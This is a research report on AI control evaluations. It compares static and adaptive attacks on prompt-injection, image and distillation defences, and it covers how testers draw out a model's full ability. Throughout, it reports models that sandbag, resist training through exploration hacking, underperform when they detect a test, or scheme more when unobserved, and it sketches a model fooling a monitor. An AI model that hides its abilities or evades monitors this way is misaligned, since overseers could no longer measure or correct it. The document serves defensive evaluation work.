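Even a well-measured q₁ may not carry over from the positive control to the real test if the system behaves differently when it suspects it is being evaluated. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, give a hypothetical case in which a model schemes in 5% of test runs, below a tolerance of 10%. If testing suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%. More test runs would not reveal this, because they would only measure the 5% more precisely. A successful attack in a test still proves that the attack is possible under those conditions, so this problem mostly weakens the evidence from failed attacks.

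Some evidence suggests that the effect is real, but its size is unclear. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which covert behaviour increased when experimenters suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and 39% of those where it did not. The most obviously dangerous tasks may have both aroused suspicion and discouraged unsafe acts, which could explain the difference. In one episode, a model concluded that it was in a simulated evaluation and took the unsafe action anyway. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

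No finite test can exclude an adversary that behaves normally until testers approve the system, as Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*. A control evaluation avoids much of this difficulty when people devise the attacks, but it returns when a model plays the adversary, because the model may be sandbagging (concealing its true ability). Suppose the skilled team is a model that genuinely tries in only one campaign out of three. Its chance of beating a weak safeguard falls from 90% to 30%, and of beating a strong one from 10% to about 3%. After a failed campaign, there is a 42% chance that the safeguard is weak, but a developer who relied on the original rates would put it at 10%.

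## Adversaries that know the defence: cases of false assurance

Even a determined red team has little chance of beating a weak safeguard if its attacks suit a different one. The easiest way to test a defence is with static attacks, which testers set in advance without regard to the defence, such as a public list of prompts that fooled last year's models. Adaptive attacks target the particular defence under test and can draw on knowledge of how it works or on its responses to earlier attempts.

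Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack more strictly. The attacker creates it after the designers have completely specified the defence, and only the threat model limits how the attacker uses knowledge of that defence. If the designers later change the defence, the attacker has to take the new version into account. A developer that rewrites its monitor's instructions after a red-team exercise would therefore need another exercise.

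Security engineers have long assumed that the adversary knows the design. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learned how it worked, as long as the key remained secret. Designs tend to leak, and an army can replace a stolen key much faster than a cipher. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) applies Kerckhoffs's principle to language models and also gives the attacker plenty of computation, so that the result reflects the strength of the defence and not the attacker's budget. Some hostile AI systems may not know the defence this well, but testing with full knowledge can expose a defence that works only while its design stays secret.

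### Image classifiers in 2018 and 2020

Much of the early evidence comes from image classifiers. The usual attack computes a gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel affects the output, and uses it to alter the image step by step towards an error. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference, whose developers all claimed that they withstood an attacker with full access. Seven made the gradient useless, for example by adding randomness or reducing the number of colours. Standard attacks then failed, although images that would fool the classifier still existed. The researchers estimated the gradients in other ways and defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. They could not refute the claims made for the remaining two, which trained the classifier on adversarial images.

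One of the defeated defences resized and padded each image at random. Its designers thought an attack covering the full range of random choices was computationally impossible, and their own strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced accuracy to zero. Another defence was combined with training on adversarial images, and the classifier scored 80% in the designers' test but 30% under an attack adapted to the defence. With the training alone, it scored about 50%, so adding the defence had made it weaker.

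Testers can catch some of these errors without inventing a better attack. An attack that can change an image without limit should always succeed, so a success rate below 100% means the attack is faulty. This check serves much the same purpose as Kaur's positive control.

An evaluation can include an adaptive attack and still be weak if the attacker has adapted badly. By 2020, designers tested nearly all new defences against adversarial examples with adaptive attacks of their own, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless circumvented all 13 defences it examined. The designers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own. The paper's successful attacks were simpler than the designers' failed ones and used existing tools. All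 but one of the design teams acknowledged that the attacks were effective, and the other did not reply.

Researchers have since shown that more than thirty published image defences are ineffective, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (2025). *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that training on adversarial images still withstands adaptive tests, but that it lowers accuracy on ordinary images and does not protect against other kinds of change. Defences with mathematical guarantees also withstand these tests, though the guarantees typically cover only changes too small to see.

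### Twelve defences for language models

When researchers turned to language models, many went back to static tests. Nasr and colleagues found that most new defences had been tested only against fixed lists of old attacks, or against general-purpose attack programs that used little computation and weren't adapted to the defence. They retested 12 defences, some meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page.

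The researchers used four families of attack:

- Gradient-based attacks adapt the method used on image classifiers to text.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it when it succeeds.
- Search methods have a model propose variations on the most promising attempts so far.
- Human red-teaming relied on an online competition with more than 500 participants, who together broke more of the scenarios they shared with the search method than it did.

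For each defence, the researchers picked an attack method they expected to work well. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new rates were above 90% for most defences. For example, Spotlighting, a defence that marks off trusted text from the rest, let through as little as 1% of one benchmark's static attacks but more than 95% of the search-based ones. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, rose from 2% to 96%.

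Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so scoring errors are unlikely to explain the change. The rates cannot be compared across defences because the researchers followed each original paper's test procedure. The rates also come from attackers who could query the defended system many times while preparing.

### What knowledge of the defence adds

Most of these attackers could observe how the defended system responded, which gave them an advantage over a static list. Some also knew how the defence worked. The results for a defence called MELON help separate the effects of these two advantages.

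MELON runs an agent twice on the same material, such as a set of emails, first with the user's real request and then with a harmless request to summarise. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction for that action probably came from the material rather than the user, so MELON flags it.

A search-based attacker that knew nothing about the MELON defence and relied on feedback alone succeeded 76% of the time. By chance, it found attacks that worked only in the first run. With full knowledge of MELON's design and code, the attacker succeeded 95% of the time, so MELON stopped only 5% of attacks instead of 24%.

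The difference grows over a five-action project like the one described earlier. If detections are independent, the uninformed attacker would finish 25% of its projects (0.76⁵) and the informed one 77% (0.95⁵). These figures come from one defence, and knowing the defence might help an attacker much less if its design has no specific weakness to exploit. It might help more if the attacker got no feedback, since the uninformed attacker would have to guess.

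### An agent that resisted the known attacks

A model's own training can also be a defence. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent built on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. The agent worked in AgentDojo, a simulated environment where it handles emails, bookings and payments and encounters prompt injections. It resisted the known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them succeeded only 11% of the time.

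CAISI then organised a red-team exercise with the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks specifically for this model. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, according to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (first published in January 2025). The red team developed its attacks on one random set of tasks and measured success on another, so it could not simply have tuned them to the test tasks. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings that the team had not used during development.

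An evaluator who had only the known attacks would have reported that the new version was more robust than the old one. That was true for those attacks, but they were a poor test of how the new version would fare against an attacker who had studied it. The model is now two years old, so the 81% figure does not describe current systems.

### Newer models and defences that held

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that static prompt injections no longer worked on the leading models by mid-2025. Even attacks that people wrote for a large competition now succeed less than 1% of the time when testers replay them against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

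Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether stronger attackers could still succeed. Their attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and results as they searched for an injection that worked. In each of 100 scenarios, the group tried to make the target model take a harmless action unrelated to its task. The researchers switched off Google's separate defences, so the results apply to the models alone. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each of two target models resisted 150 attempts.

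| Model running the attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted | Gemini 4 Argon resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 76% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 77% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 34% | 87% |

All four attackers were adaptive, but a developer who used only the first three would have seen no successful attacks on Gemini 4 Argon. With 100 scenarios, the 3/n rule would have put the upper limit on the success rate at about 3%. The strongest attacker succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts, and in 34% within 320.

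The weaker attackers were still useful for finding models with very weak safeguards. Three leading models with downloadable weights, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, resisted at most 9% of scenarios against any of the four attackers. A test can therefore be good at telling poor safeguards from good ones but bad at telling good ones from excellent ones.

Information about the target helped attackers here too. When Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked Gemini 4 Argon, being able to read the target's reasoning lowered the share of scenarios the target resisted from 100% to 92%. In another comparison, Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash without prepared strategies. The target resisted 35% of scenarios when the attacker treated each one separately, but only 5% when the attacker could reuse what had worked in earlier ones.

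OpenAI has reported stronger results for GPT-5.6. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained specifically to find prompt injections. In scenarios held out from training, the model's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for a 2025 competition. However, OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so an attacker with a different style might do better. The competition attacks had been written against earlier models and not adapted to GPT-5.6.

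The same doubt applies to *CoER* (2026), which trained a defence and an attacker against each other, then froze the defence and trained the attacker further. The attacker succeeded in at most seven of 1,187 cases. That is an impressive result against an attacker with time to adapt, but this one began its further training as an attacker the defence had already learned to resist.

Other defences do not depend on the model's ability to resist attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences under static attacks and under an adaptive search limited to six rounds. PIGuard, a program that screens what an agent reads, stopped every static attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini but let through 28% of the adaptive ones. It let through 71% in a test by Nasr and colleagues, which used far more computation and gave the attacker the filter's confidence scores. The two tests also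 differ in other ways, but the same filter could have passed or failed an evaluation depending on the attacker.

PIGuard's performance also varied widely between tasks. The adaptive attacks succeeded 17% of the time when the user specified exactly what to do, and 54% when the user left the choice of action to a document, such as a to-do list. An attacker that could wait for tasks of the second kind would face a much weaker defence than PIGuard's average indicates.

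The defences that held up best restricted what the agent could do instead of trying to recognise malicious text. Progent limits which tools an agent may use for a given request. CaMeL and ROPE track where information came from, so that outside text cannot trigger an important action. The adaptive search succeeded against Progent only 7.7% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it also caused the largest loss in the agent's ability to complete ordinary tasks. ROPE did well with a smaller loss, though some of the AutoDojo researchers also designed it.

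Ma and colleagues' attacker did not know which defence it faced and had only six rounds. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing defences like Progent and CaMeL against a stronger attacker, one that is optimised and knows the policy. It treats the outcome as an open question.

A simple check in ordinary program code has survived a longer attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences meant to keep a model from revealing secrets, using an attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was a filter that checked each response before delivery, which leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Those attacks built on one another, so they amount to far fewer than 15,000 independent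 trials. The filter's task was also easier than that of most monitors in a control evaluation, because its designers knew which secrets to look for, whereas nobody can list in advance every way to sabotage a program.

### A defence against copying

An attacker can overturn an evaluation's result without knowing the defence. AI companies worry about distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's answers and trains a cheaper model on them. One defence alters the answers to make them less useful for training. In its original evaluation, it reduced the copy's accuracy by about 40% and the original model's by 20%. The attacker in that evaluation asked each of 5,231 mathematics questions once and trained on whatever answers came back.

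Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) repeated the evaluation with a slightly stronger attacker in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*. When this attacker deleted repetitive passages from the answers before training, the copy regained much of its lost accuracy, with no extra queries and no knowledge of the defence. With twice as many queries, the attacker could ask some questions again, and it almost fully restored the copy's accuracy at the defence's three mildest settings. When the attacker could also control how each answer began, as some companies' services allow, it used a larger number of queries to almost fully restore accuracy at all five settings tested.

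The original limit of one query per question came from the size of the dataset, not from an estimate of how many queries a competitor could afford. Libon and colleagues suggest that a more realistic test would give an attacker at least as many queries as honest customers need. The defence makes answers worse for those customers too, and they would ask again when an answer was wrong. Control evaluations could set a similar minimum. If an agent can run its code 20 times during normal work, a red team allowed to run its code only once is weaker than the agent it represents.

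### What the failed evaluations had in common

In all these cases, testers or readers could mistake a poor attack's failure for a sign of a strong defence. The image attacks had no gradient to follow, the known attacks on Claude predated the model, and the competitor in the distillation study did not even clean up its data. The problem also affects attempts to detect concealed ability. Taylor and colleagues found that auditing mostly worked against models built with little effort but mostly failed against models built to defeat it.

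In Kaur's formula, the original tests had a low q₁ (the chance of beating a weak safeguard), and few designers seem to have checked it by trying their attack on a defence they knew to be weak. *RAISED* (2026) reported its results more carefully. It tested a published adaptive attack on several defended models, including its own. In most cases the attack never received a reward, so it could not learn which attempts were better than others. *RAISED* therefore did not present these failed searches as evidence of robustness.

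Most of the later successes did not require a new kind of attack. Tramèr and colleagues used existing tools, and Nasr and colleagues mainly tuned known methods and gave them more computation. Carlini and colleagues had already complained in 2019 that many image defences had fallen to existing attacks without modification. The original evaluators probably spent too little time working out why an attack had failed. Designers have less reason than outsiders to do this, since a successful attack would ruin their own result. But as Nasr and colleagues point out, designers are often best placed to find a weakness because they know the defence so well.

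Nearly all of this evidence concerns outsiders who manipulate a model through its inputs. A monitor may catch a hostile AI system before it has learned much from its mistakes, so the 90% success rates are poor predictions of how often such a system would get past its monitors. They are more useful for judging how much a developer should trust a low success rate from a red team that has not studied the monitor.

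### Whether publication favours broken defences

These cases might give too bleak a picture if researchers mainly publish the attacks that work. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that a surprising vulnerability is often easier to publish than a gradual improvement in security. Researchers need only one convincing success to publish an attack, but to publish a defence they have to claim that it withstands every attack tried, and a later attack can overturn that claim. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers, of which 64 were mainly about attacks and 18 about defences. This imbalance is consistent with the argument but does not prove it, because there may be more kinds of attack to study. Chu also notes that the survey does not count the defences that companies use.

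There is also a bias in the other direction. According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), reviewers find a claim of near-perfect robustness more tempting than one of slight improvement. The paper examines Sabre, a defence that a leading security conference accepted even though bugs in its evaluation made it look far stronger than it was. Correcting one line of code broke the defence. If conferences favour defences with excellent scores, they will tend to select those whose designers attacked them badly. Designers who attack their own work competently and break it may never publish it.

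This selection limits what the published cases can show about q₁. All 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had passed their designers' tests, but a defence that failed those tests would probably not have been in the sample. The results therefore can't show how often designers' tests miss a flaw. They are better evidence of how often a published defence is weak.

How well these results estimate a general failure rate depends on how the researchers chose their targets. Athalye and colleagues tested every defence at the conference that met their criteria, and broke seven of the nine at least partly. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, and they state that they did not use the results to decide which ones to report. If fewer than 79% of similar published defences had been breakable, the chance of breaking 13 out of 13 would have been below 5%. This calculation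 treats the 13 as independent random draws, which is a generous assumption because some of them failed in similar ways. Nasr and colleagues also chose their 12 for variety, so their results do not give a reliable failure rate for language-model defences in general.

Broader comparisons find a smaller gap between static and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful static attack on each of several defences with the most successful adaptive one. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On another, the adaptive rate was 11.5 percentage points higher. In Ma and colleagues' study, the static attack succeeded more often than the adaptive one against some of the weakest defences, partly because the adaptive search had to produce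 something different from the attacks it started with. A red team that reports only its adaptive results could therefore understate the risk, and running the old attacks too takes little extra work.

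## Bringing out an AI adversary's full ability

A model that plays the adversary may refuse part of the task, misread its instructions, lack a tool it needs or hold back on purpose. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what the model could do with better elicitation. In a control evaluation, a large gap makes the monitor look better than it is.

Testers cannot observe the whole gap, because they never know whether a better method exists. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) count a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do the task well on a representative set of inputs. A request to translate French words that comes with a dictionary would not count, because the prompt supplies the capability. One successful prompt therefore proves that a model has a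 capability, but no number of failed prompts can prove that it lacks one, because an untried prompt might still work.

METR (2024), an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, described its own early guidelines on elicitation as informed guesses. It also tried to measure how much elicitation improves performance by giving a series of agents 195 moderately easy tasks, such as repairing a server or building a simple web service. An agent built on GPT-4 before OpenAI's post-training (the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) had a success rate of 5%. The same agent program reached 30% with the version OpenAI released in June 2023. METR then added better prompts, more tools and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the rate to 38%, but that increase was not statistically significant.

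These models are long out of date, and the figures were rough even at the time. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so more effort might have narrowed the first gap. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, so full access might have widened the second. Still, the result suggests that a developer's own training closes much of the gap and leaves testers struggling to find another large gain. But developers train their models for ordinary work, and METR warned that there might be more room for improvement in dangerous abilities further from the tasks OpenAI had optimised for. Hiding sabotage from a monitor is presumably one of those abilities.

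### Standing in for a person or for a model

In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Joshua Clymer explains that elicitation has to give testers a bounding adversary, one at least as dangerous as the untrusted person or model it replaces in the test. If the safeguards hold against this adversary, they should also hold against the original.

Human-bounding elicitation covers what a person could do with the model, such as prompting it cleverly or training it further. Testers can judge whether they have done enough by comparing their red team's labour and skill with those of likely attackers. A red team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists likely to try this. The comparison gets harder if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because no red team can match everything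 that outside researchers will invent later. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat the test as methods improve.

Generalisation-bounding elicitation covers what the model itself might do if something in deployment brings out dangerous behaviour that the test did not. This is the main concern in a control evaluation. Comparing the red team's skill with that of human attackers doesn't resolve it, because a red team could be better at prompting than any criminal and still miss an ability that the model conceals. Testers need an argument that their method removes every likely reason for the model to underperform.

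Sandbagging is only one reason a model may not show its full ability as an adversary. Redwood Research also lists an aversion to harmful tasks that survives the developer's attempts to remove it, and a tendency to imitate people. For example, a model asked to fool a detector that reads its internal activity may write what a person would say in reply instead of working out how to fool the detector.

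### Prompting

Prompting requires only access to the model and someone to write the instructions. Testers usually want a helpful-only model, a version the developer has trained to follow requests without refusing. If that training includes some dangerous tasks, it will probably remove a general aversion to harm, since the aversion would show up during training. But it may not remove sandbagging that the model reserves for a few important tasks.

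Prompts can also fail by accident. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A red team that described its scenario clumsily might similarly get worse attacks, with no sign that a different description would have helped.

Taylor and colleagues tested prompting in an auditing game, in which one team secretly trained some models to underperform and another tried to identify them. The auditors used worked examples and 16 other system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation), including Bible verses and instructions to do badly. They expected a sandbagging model to improve more than an honest one when a prompt happened to unlock its full ability. But Cedar, one of the sandbaggers, gained less from prompting than two honest models did. Many prompts, even apparently irrelevant ones, raised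 honest models' scores, and different models responded to different prompts. Before they were allowed to train the models, the auditors declared Cedar the only one fit for deployment.

Choosing the best of many prompts introduces the same bias as choosing the best of many attacks, unless testers measure the winner on fresh tasks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, calls skipping this step one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends setting aside two to five tasks for exploration, using 70–80% of the tasks to tune the prompts and settings, and keeping the remaining 20–30% for the final measurement. The guide does not cover red-teaming, but CAISI took the same precaution with its attacks on Claude.

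### Tools and scaffolding

Scaffolding is the program around a model that lets it act repeatedly, use tools and see the results. In its guidelines, METR wanted every agent to have, at a minimum, room to reason before acting, a command line and a way to manage tasks too long for the model to read at once. An attacker in a control evaluation might also need a copy of the monitor to practise against.

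Scaffolding takes engineering time to build, and bad scaffolding can make a model perform worse. In METR's tests, two widely used open-source agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's own very simple one with the same model. Small shortfalls also multiply. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives an example in which nine factors, such as tools, reasoning and scaffolding, each preserve 90% of a system's ability but together preserve only 39% (0.9⁹). The calculation assumes that the factors are independent, but in practice a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another.

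Readers often cannot tell how well testers brought out a model's full ability. Of the published reasoning-model evaluations that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. A control evaluation that omitted this would be hard to interpret, because a model that plans its sabotage before acting could be a very different adversary from one that doesn't.

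The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced a checklist in July 2025 to make this work more consistent. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* covers access to tools, prompts that encourage planning, choosing the best of several responses, scaffolding, and groups of models that criticise one another's work. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would.

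The checklist has three aims. The first is scientific rigour, which involves setting a baseline, choosing the type of analysis, running a pilot study and keeping the test data separate. The second is sharing knowledge by reporting results in a common format and including the techniques that failed. The third is craftsmanship, which means fixing gross failures, checking that the model uses its tools properly and trying every prompt that might help. AISI regards some of this work as intuitive, and its norms for it are still evolving. AISI has since reported that raising an agent's compute limit also changes its measured ability.

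AISI also uses elicitation to represent criminals with different levels of technical skill, expertise and computing power, which suits human-bounding elicitation. In a control evaluation, testers should not leave out a technique just because few criminals could use it, since it may reveal an ability that a hostile model could use unaided.

A checklist will mostly catch accidental underperformance. A model can also underperform deliberately to hide an ability, even with excellent tools, so testers who suspect this kind of sandbagging have to try changing the model itself.

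### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, testers collect examples of the task done well and adjust the model's weights to make it more likely to produce similar answers. They need good demonstrations and either access to the weights or a service that will do the training.

To find out when this works, Greenblatt and colleagues created models with hidden abilities that they could measure. They trained each model to give a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, and compared the result with the model's performance with the password.

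For tasks with long answers, such as writing a program or solving a math problem, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a full solution. Demonstrations in one subject often unlocked others, even when the researchers had given each subject its own password. Training on a subject the researchers had never locked was much less effective.

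In a task where models had to explain what was wrong with a program, performance stayed well below the password level even with many high-quality demonstrations, probably because the models could not imitate them well. Performance came very close to that level when the researchers used the strong model's own answers as demonstrations, but testers facing a real hidden ability would not have those answers. Models may also be harder to unlock if they learned to hide the ability early. In an experiment with very small models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards.

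Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues compared several methods on password-locked models in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). They found that fine-tuning methods were generally the most effective, according to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026). One of these was anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to comply with harmful requests. When Taylor and colleagues tried it on their sandbaggers, refusals almost disappeared, but scores on most tasks fell. They note that earlier studies often used training examples much closer to the test tasks.

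Training on a single correct demonstration of the task improved the performance of both of Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models. One of them, Oak, underperformed only on computer-security challenges. The auditors correctly suspected this but ran out of time to train Oak on a security challenge. They trained it on other tasks instead, saw no improvement on the security challenges and dropped their suspicion. When the researchers later trained Oak on one solved challenge, its success rate rose by 35 percentage points.

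Its password raised the rate by only 13 points, so much of that gain was probably new learning or the removal of ordinary weaknesses. Honest models sometimes improved too, so fine-tuning is an awkward test of whether a model is sandbagging. But it is a good way to stop sandbagging, which is usually what a red team needs, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use it for that purpose. However, a trained attacker may have skills that the deployed system would lack, so the test could overstate the risk.

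### Reinforcement learning

If testers cannot demonstrate a good attack but can recognise one, they can use reinforcement learning to reward the model for its better attempts, as Nasr and colleagues did. This requires a reliable score, a lot of computation and a model that succeeds at least occasionally.

Greenblatt and colleagues found that reinforcement learning often recovered most of the hidden ability in their password-locked models. How well it worked depended on how bad the visible behaviour was. Locked models that imitated a weaker model which could hardly solve any mathematics problems seldom produced a correct solution that training could reinforce. When locked models imitated random text, reinforcement learning could not recover the ability at all.

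A common version of the method, called GRPO, shows why. The model answers the same problem several times, and training compares each score with the average for that group. If all the answers score the same, there is no difference to learn from. Suppose each of n attempts independently succeeds with probability p and scores either one or zero. The chance that the group contains both successes and failures is

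1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In eight attempts, a model that succeeds a quarter of the time has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, while a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 0.8% chance. A sandbagging model could therefore block training that relies on successful attempts by almost never succeeding.

This tactic is called exploration hacking, and Jang and colleagues tested whether it could work. They trained models with 14 billion parameters to underperform, then used reinforcement learning to try to recover the lost ability. One model had learned to give wrong answers to multiple-choice biology questions, and reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 25%, the level of chance, to over 50%. Another had learned to choose the shortest answer, and its accuracy did not improve, even though it followed its rule less reliably than the first model did. This is probably because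 a fixed rule tends to give the same answer on every attempt, so the scores seldom differ between attempts.

The researchers also built models that underperformed only when they saw signs of a test. One wrote subtly faulty programs if the task mentioned software that AISI uses for its evaluations. Its programs passed about 65% of their checks without that cue and about 20% with it. Training did not recover the hidden ability of the most thoroughly locked version, which still performed fully on tasks without the cue. Another model, which answered biology questions using a search tool, became less accurate in the test setting while the researchers were rewarding it for accuracy.

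Supervised fine-tuning undid the resistance quickly. The search model's accuracy in the test setting rose from 80% to 98% after ten training steps, and the programming model recovered fully after about 100. Models that were only told to underperform were also easy to recover. On one programming benchmark, reinforcement learning restored such a model within 100 steps, while a model trained to resist did so for more than 500.

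Jang and colleagues used only one family of models and one learning algorithm, so a different algorithm might have done better. They suggest that a more finely graded score makes resistance harder, because attempts then tend to get different scores. In a control evaluation, testers could reward an attacker for every reduction in the monitor's suspicion, not just for escaping detection. Greenblatt and colleagues found that graded scores sped up training somewhat but made little difference to the final result, but the models in that study imitated a weaker model and had no strategy for resisting.

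Testers can also intervene in the search. Redwood Research suggests that people could propose promising strategies and check that the model carries them out competently. If the model performs suspiciously badly, they could write the missing actions themselves and train the model on them.

Jang and colleagues tested whether models would resist without being trained to. They told several leading models that they were in training and that showing high ability would lead to shutdown or retraining. When the researchers also suggested a strategy for underperforming, Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by up to about 58 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 45. When told only that they were in training, most models answered honestly or withheld dangerous information for safety reasons. Both models have since had successors, but the result shows that models could already carry out such a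 plan when given one.

### The premises behind an upper bound

To treat the result after fine-tuning as an approximate upper bound on what a model can do, and not just a lower one, testers need the premises that Redwood Research sets out:

- If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
- The training signal penalises underperformance.
- Training removes the underperformance that it penalises.

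If testers are 90% confident in each of the three premises, their confidence that all three hold can be no higher than 90% and may be as low as 70%. The remaining doubt is about whether the test supports the bound. The bound itself could still be correct if a premise fails.

Oak is a counterexample to the first premise. It underperformed on security challenges but not on the tasks the auditors used for training. Redwood Research gives the example of a developer with ten dangerous tasks who randomly puts five in the training set and five in the test set. If the model sandbags only on colluding with other models, that task has a 50% chance of landing in the test set, in which case the model is never trained on it. The developer would then see a poor score and might conclude that the model cannot collude.

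Testers can reduce this problem by putting examples of every kind of attack in both sets. But if the two sets are too similar, the training may teach the model a skill it lacked. Even with careful splitting, a model in supervised training sees text that someone else wrote, while in the test it continues its own text. If it can tell these apart, it could imitate the demonstrations faithfully and still sandbag in the test. As a possible remedy, Redwood Research describes having people replace parts of the model's own output at irregular intervals, so that the model cannot predict which words will come from a person.

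Developers can try to avoid the argument about training by showing that sandbagging is unlikely. Redwood Research suggests looking for a suspicious pattern of abilities, such as failing easy problems but solving hard ones. Cedar had no such pattern, because its makers had trained it to imitate a real, weaker model. Meanwhile, the auditors grew suspicious of an honest model that was simply weaker than they had expected.

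### When the model is better than its teachers

The second premise, that training penalises underperformance, is doubtful when a model is more capable than the people who train it. In supervised fine-tuning, the model scores best by matching the demonstrations. If those show only a competent attack, training doesn't reward a model that could do better for doing so, and may even lower its performance to the demonstrators' level.

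Greenblatt and colleagues saw a small version of this when they used a weaker model, Llama 7B, to write the demonstrations. The password-locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often fell far short of their own hidden ability, and more demonstrations did not close the gap. They pointed out that this weakens some real evaluations, such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

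A weaker teacher can be enough if its demonstrations are good. Jang and colleagues recovered their programming model's ability with examples from a model less than a third of its size, filtered to keep only the high-quality ones. Llama 7B's demonstrations often contained mistakes. Filtering can only select from what the teacher produces, so an attack that is beyond every available demonstrator will not be among the examples.

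People can partly compensate by working slowly. A person might spend a week constructing or judging an action that an AI agent produces in five minutes. This helps less when the model has an advantage that extra time can't make up for. Redwood Research imagines a model that recognises the owner of an anonymous account from their writing style and uses this to convince a monitor that it is not in a test. A tester in a hurry would be unlikely to think of that, let alone demonstrate it.

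The best method for a model may also differ from the best method for a person. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. Training an agent to check as rarely as the experts did might make it perform worse. Reinforcement learning lets a model find its own methods, but the people or programs judging its attempts have to recognise good ones. If human judges cannot tell an excellent attack from a mediocre one, training may teach the model to exploit their mistakes instead.

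### Testing the elicitation itself

The third premise, that training removes the underperformance it penalises, has the best experimental support, at least for supervised fine-tuning. Simple sandbagging should be easy to train away because the model only has to stop doing something, and the experiments with password-locked models are consistent with this. Rare sandbagging is harder to train away because a model that underperforms on one training task in 1,000 loses at most 0.1% of the available reward. Training therefore puts little pressure on it to stop, even though a control evaluation might depend on that task.

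Redwood Research recommends checking elicitation methods on models that researchers have deliberately made to sandbag, as Greenblatt and colleagues did. This check is a positive control, much like the weakened safeguard in Kaur's method. If an elicitation method cannot recover an ability that testers know the model is hiding, they should not rely on it to find one they don't know about.

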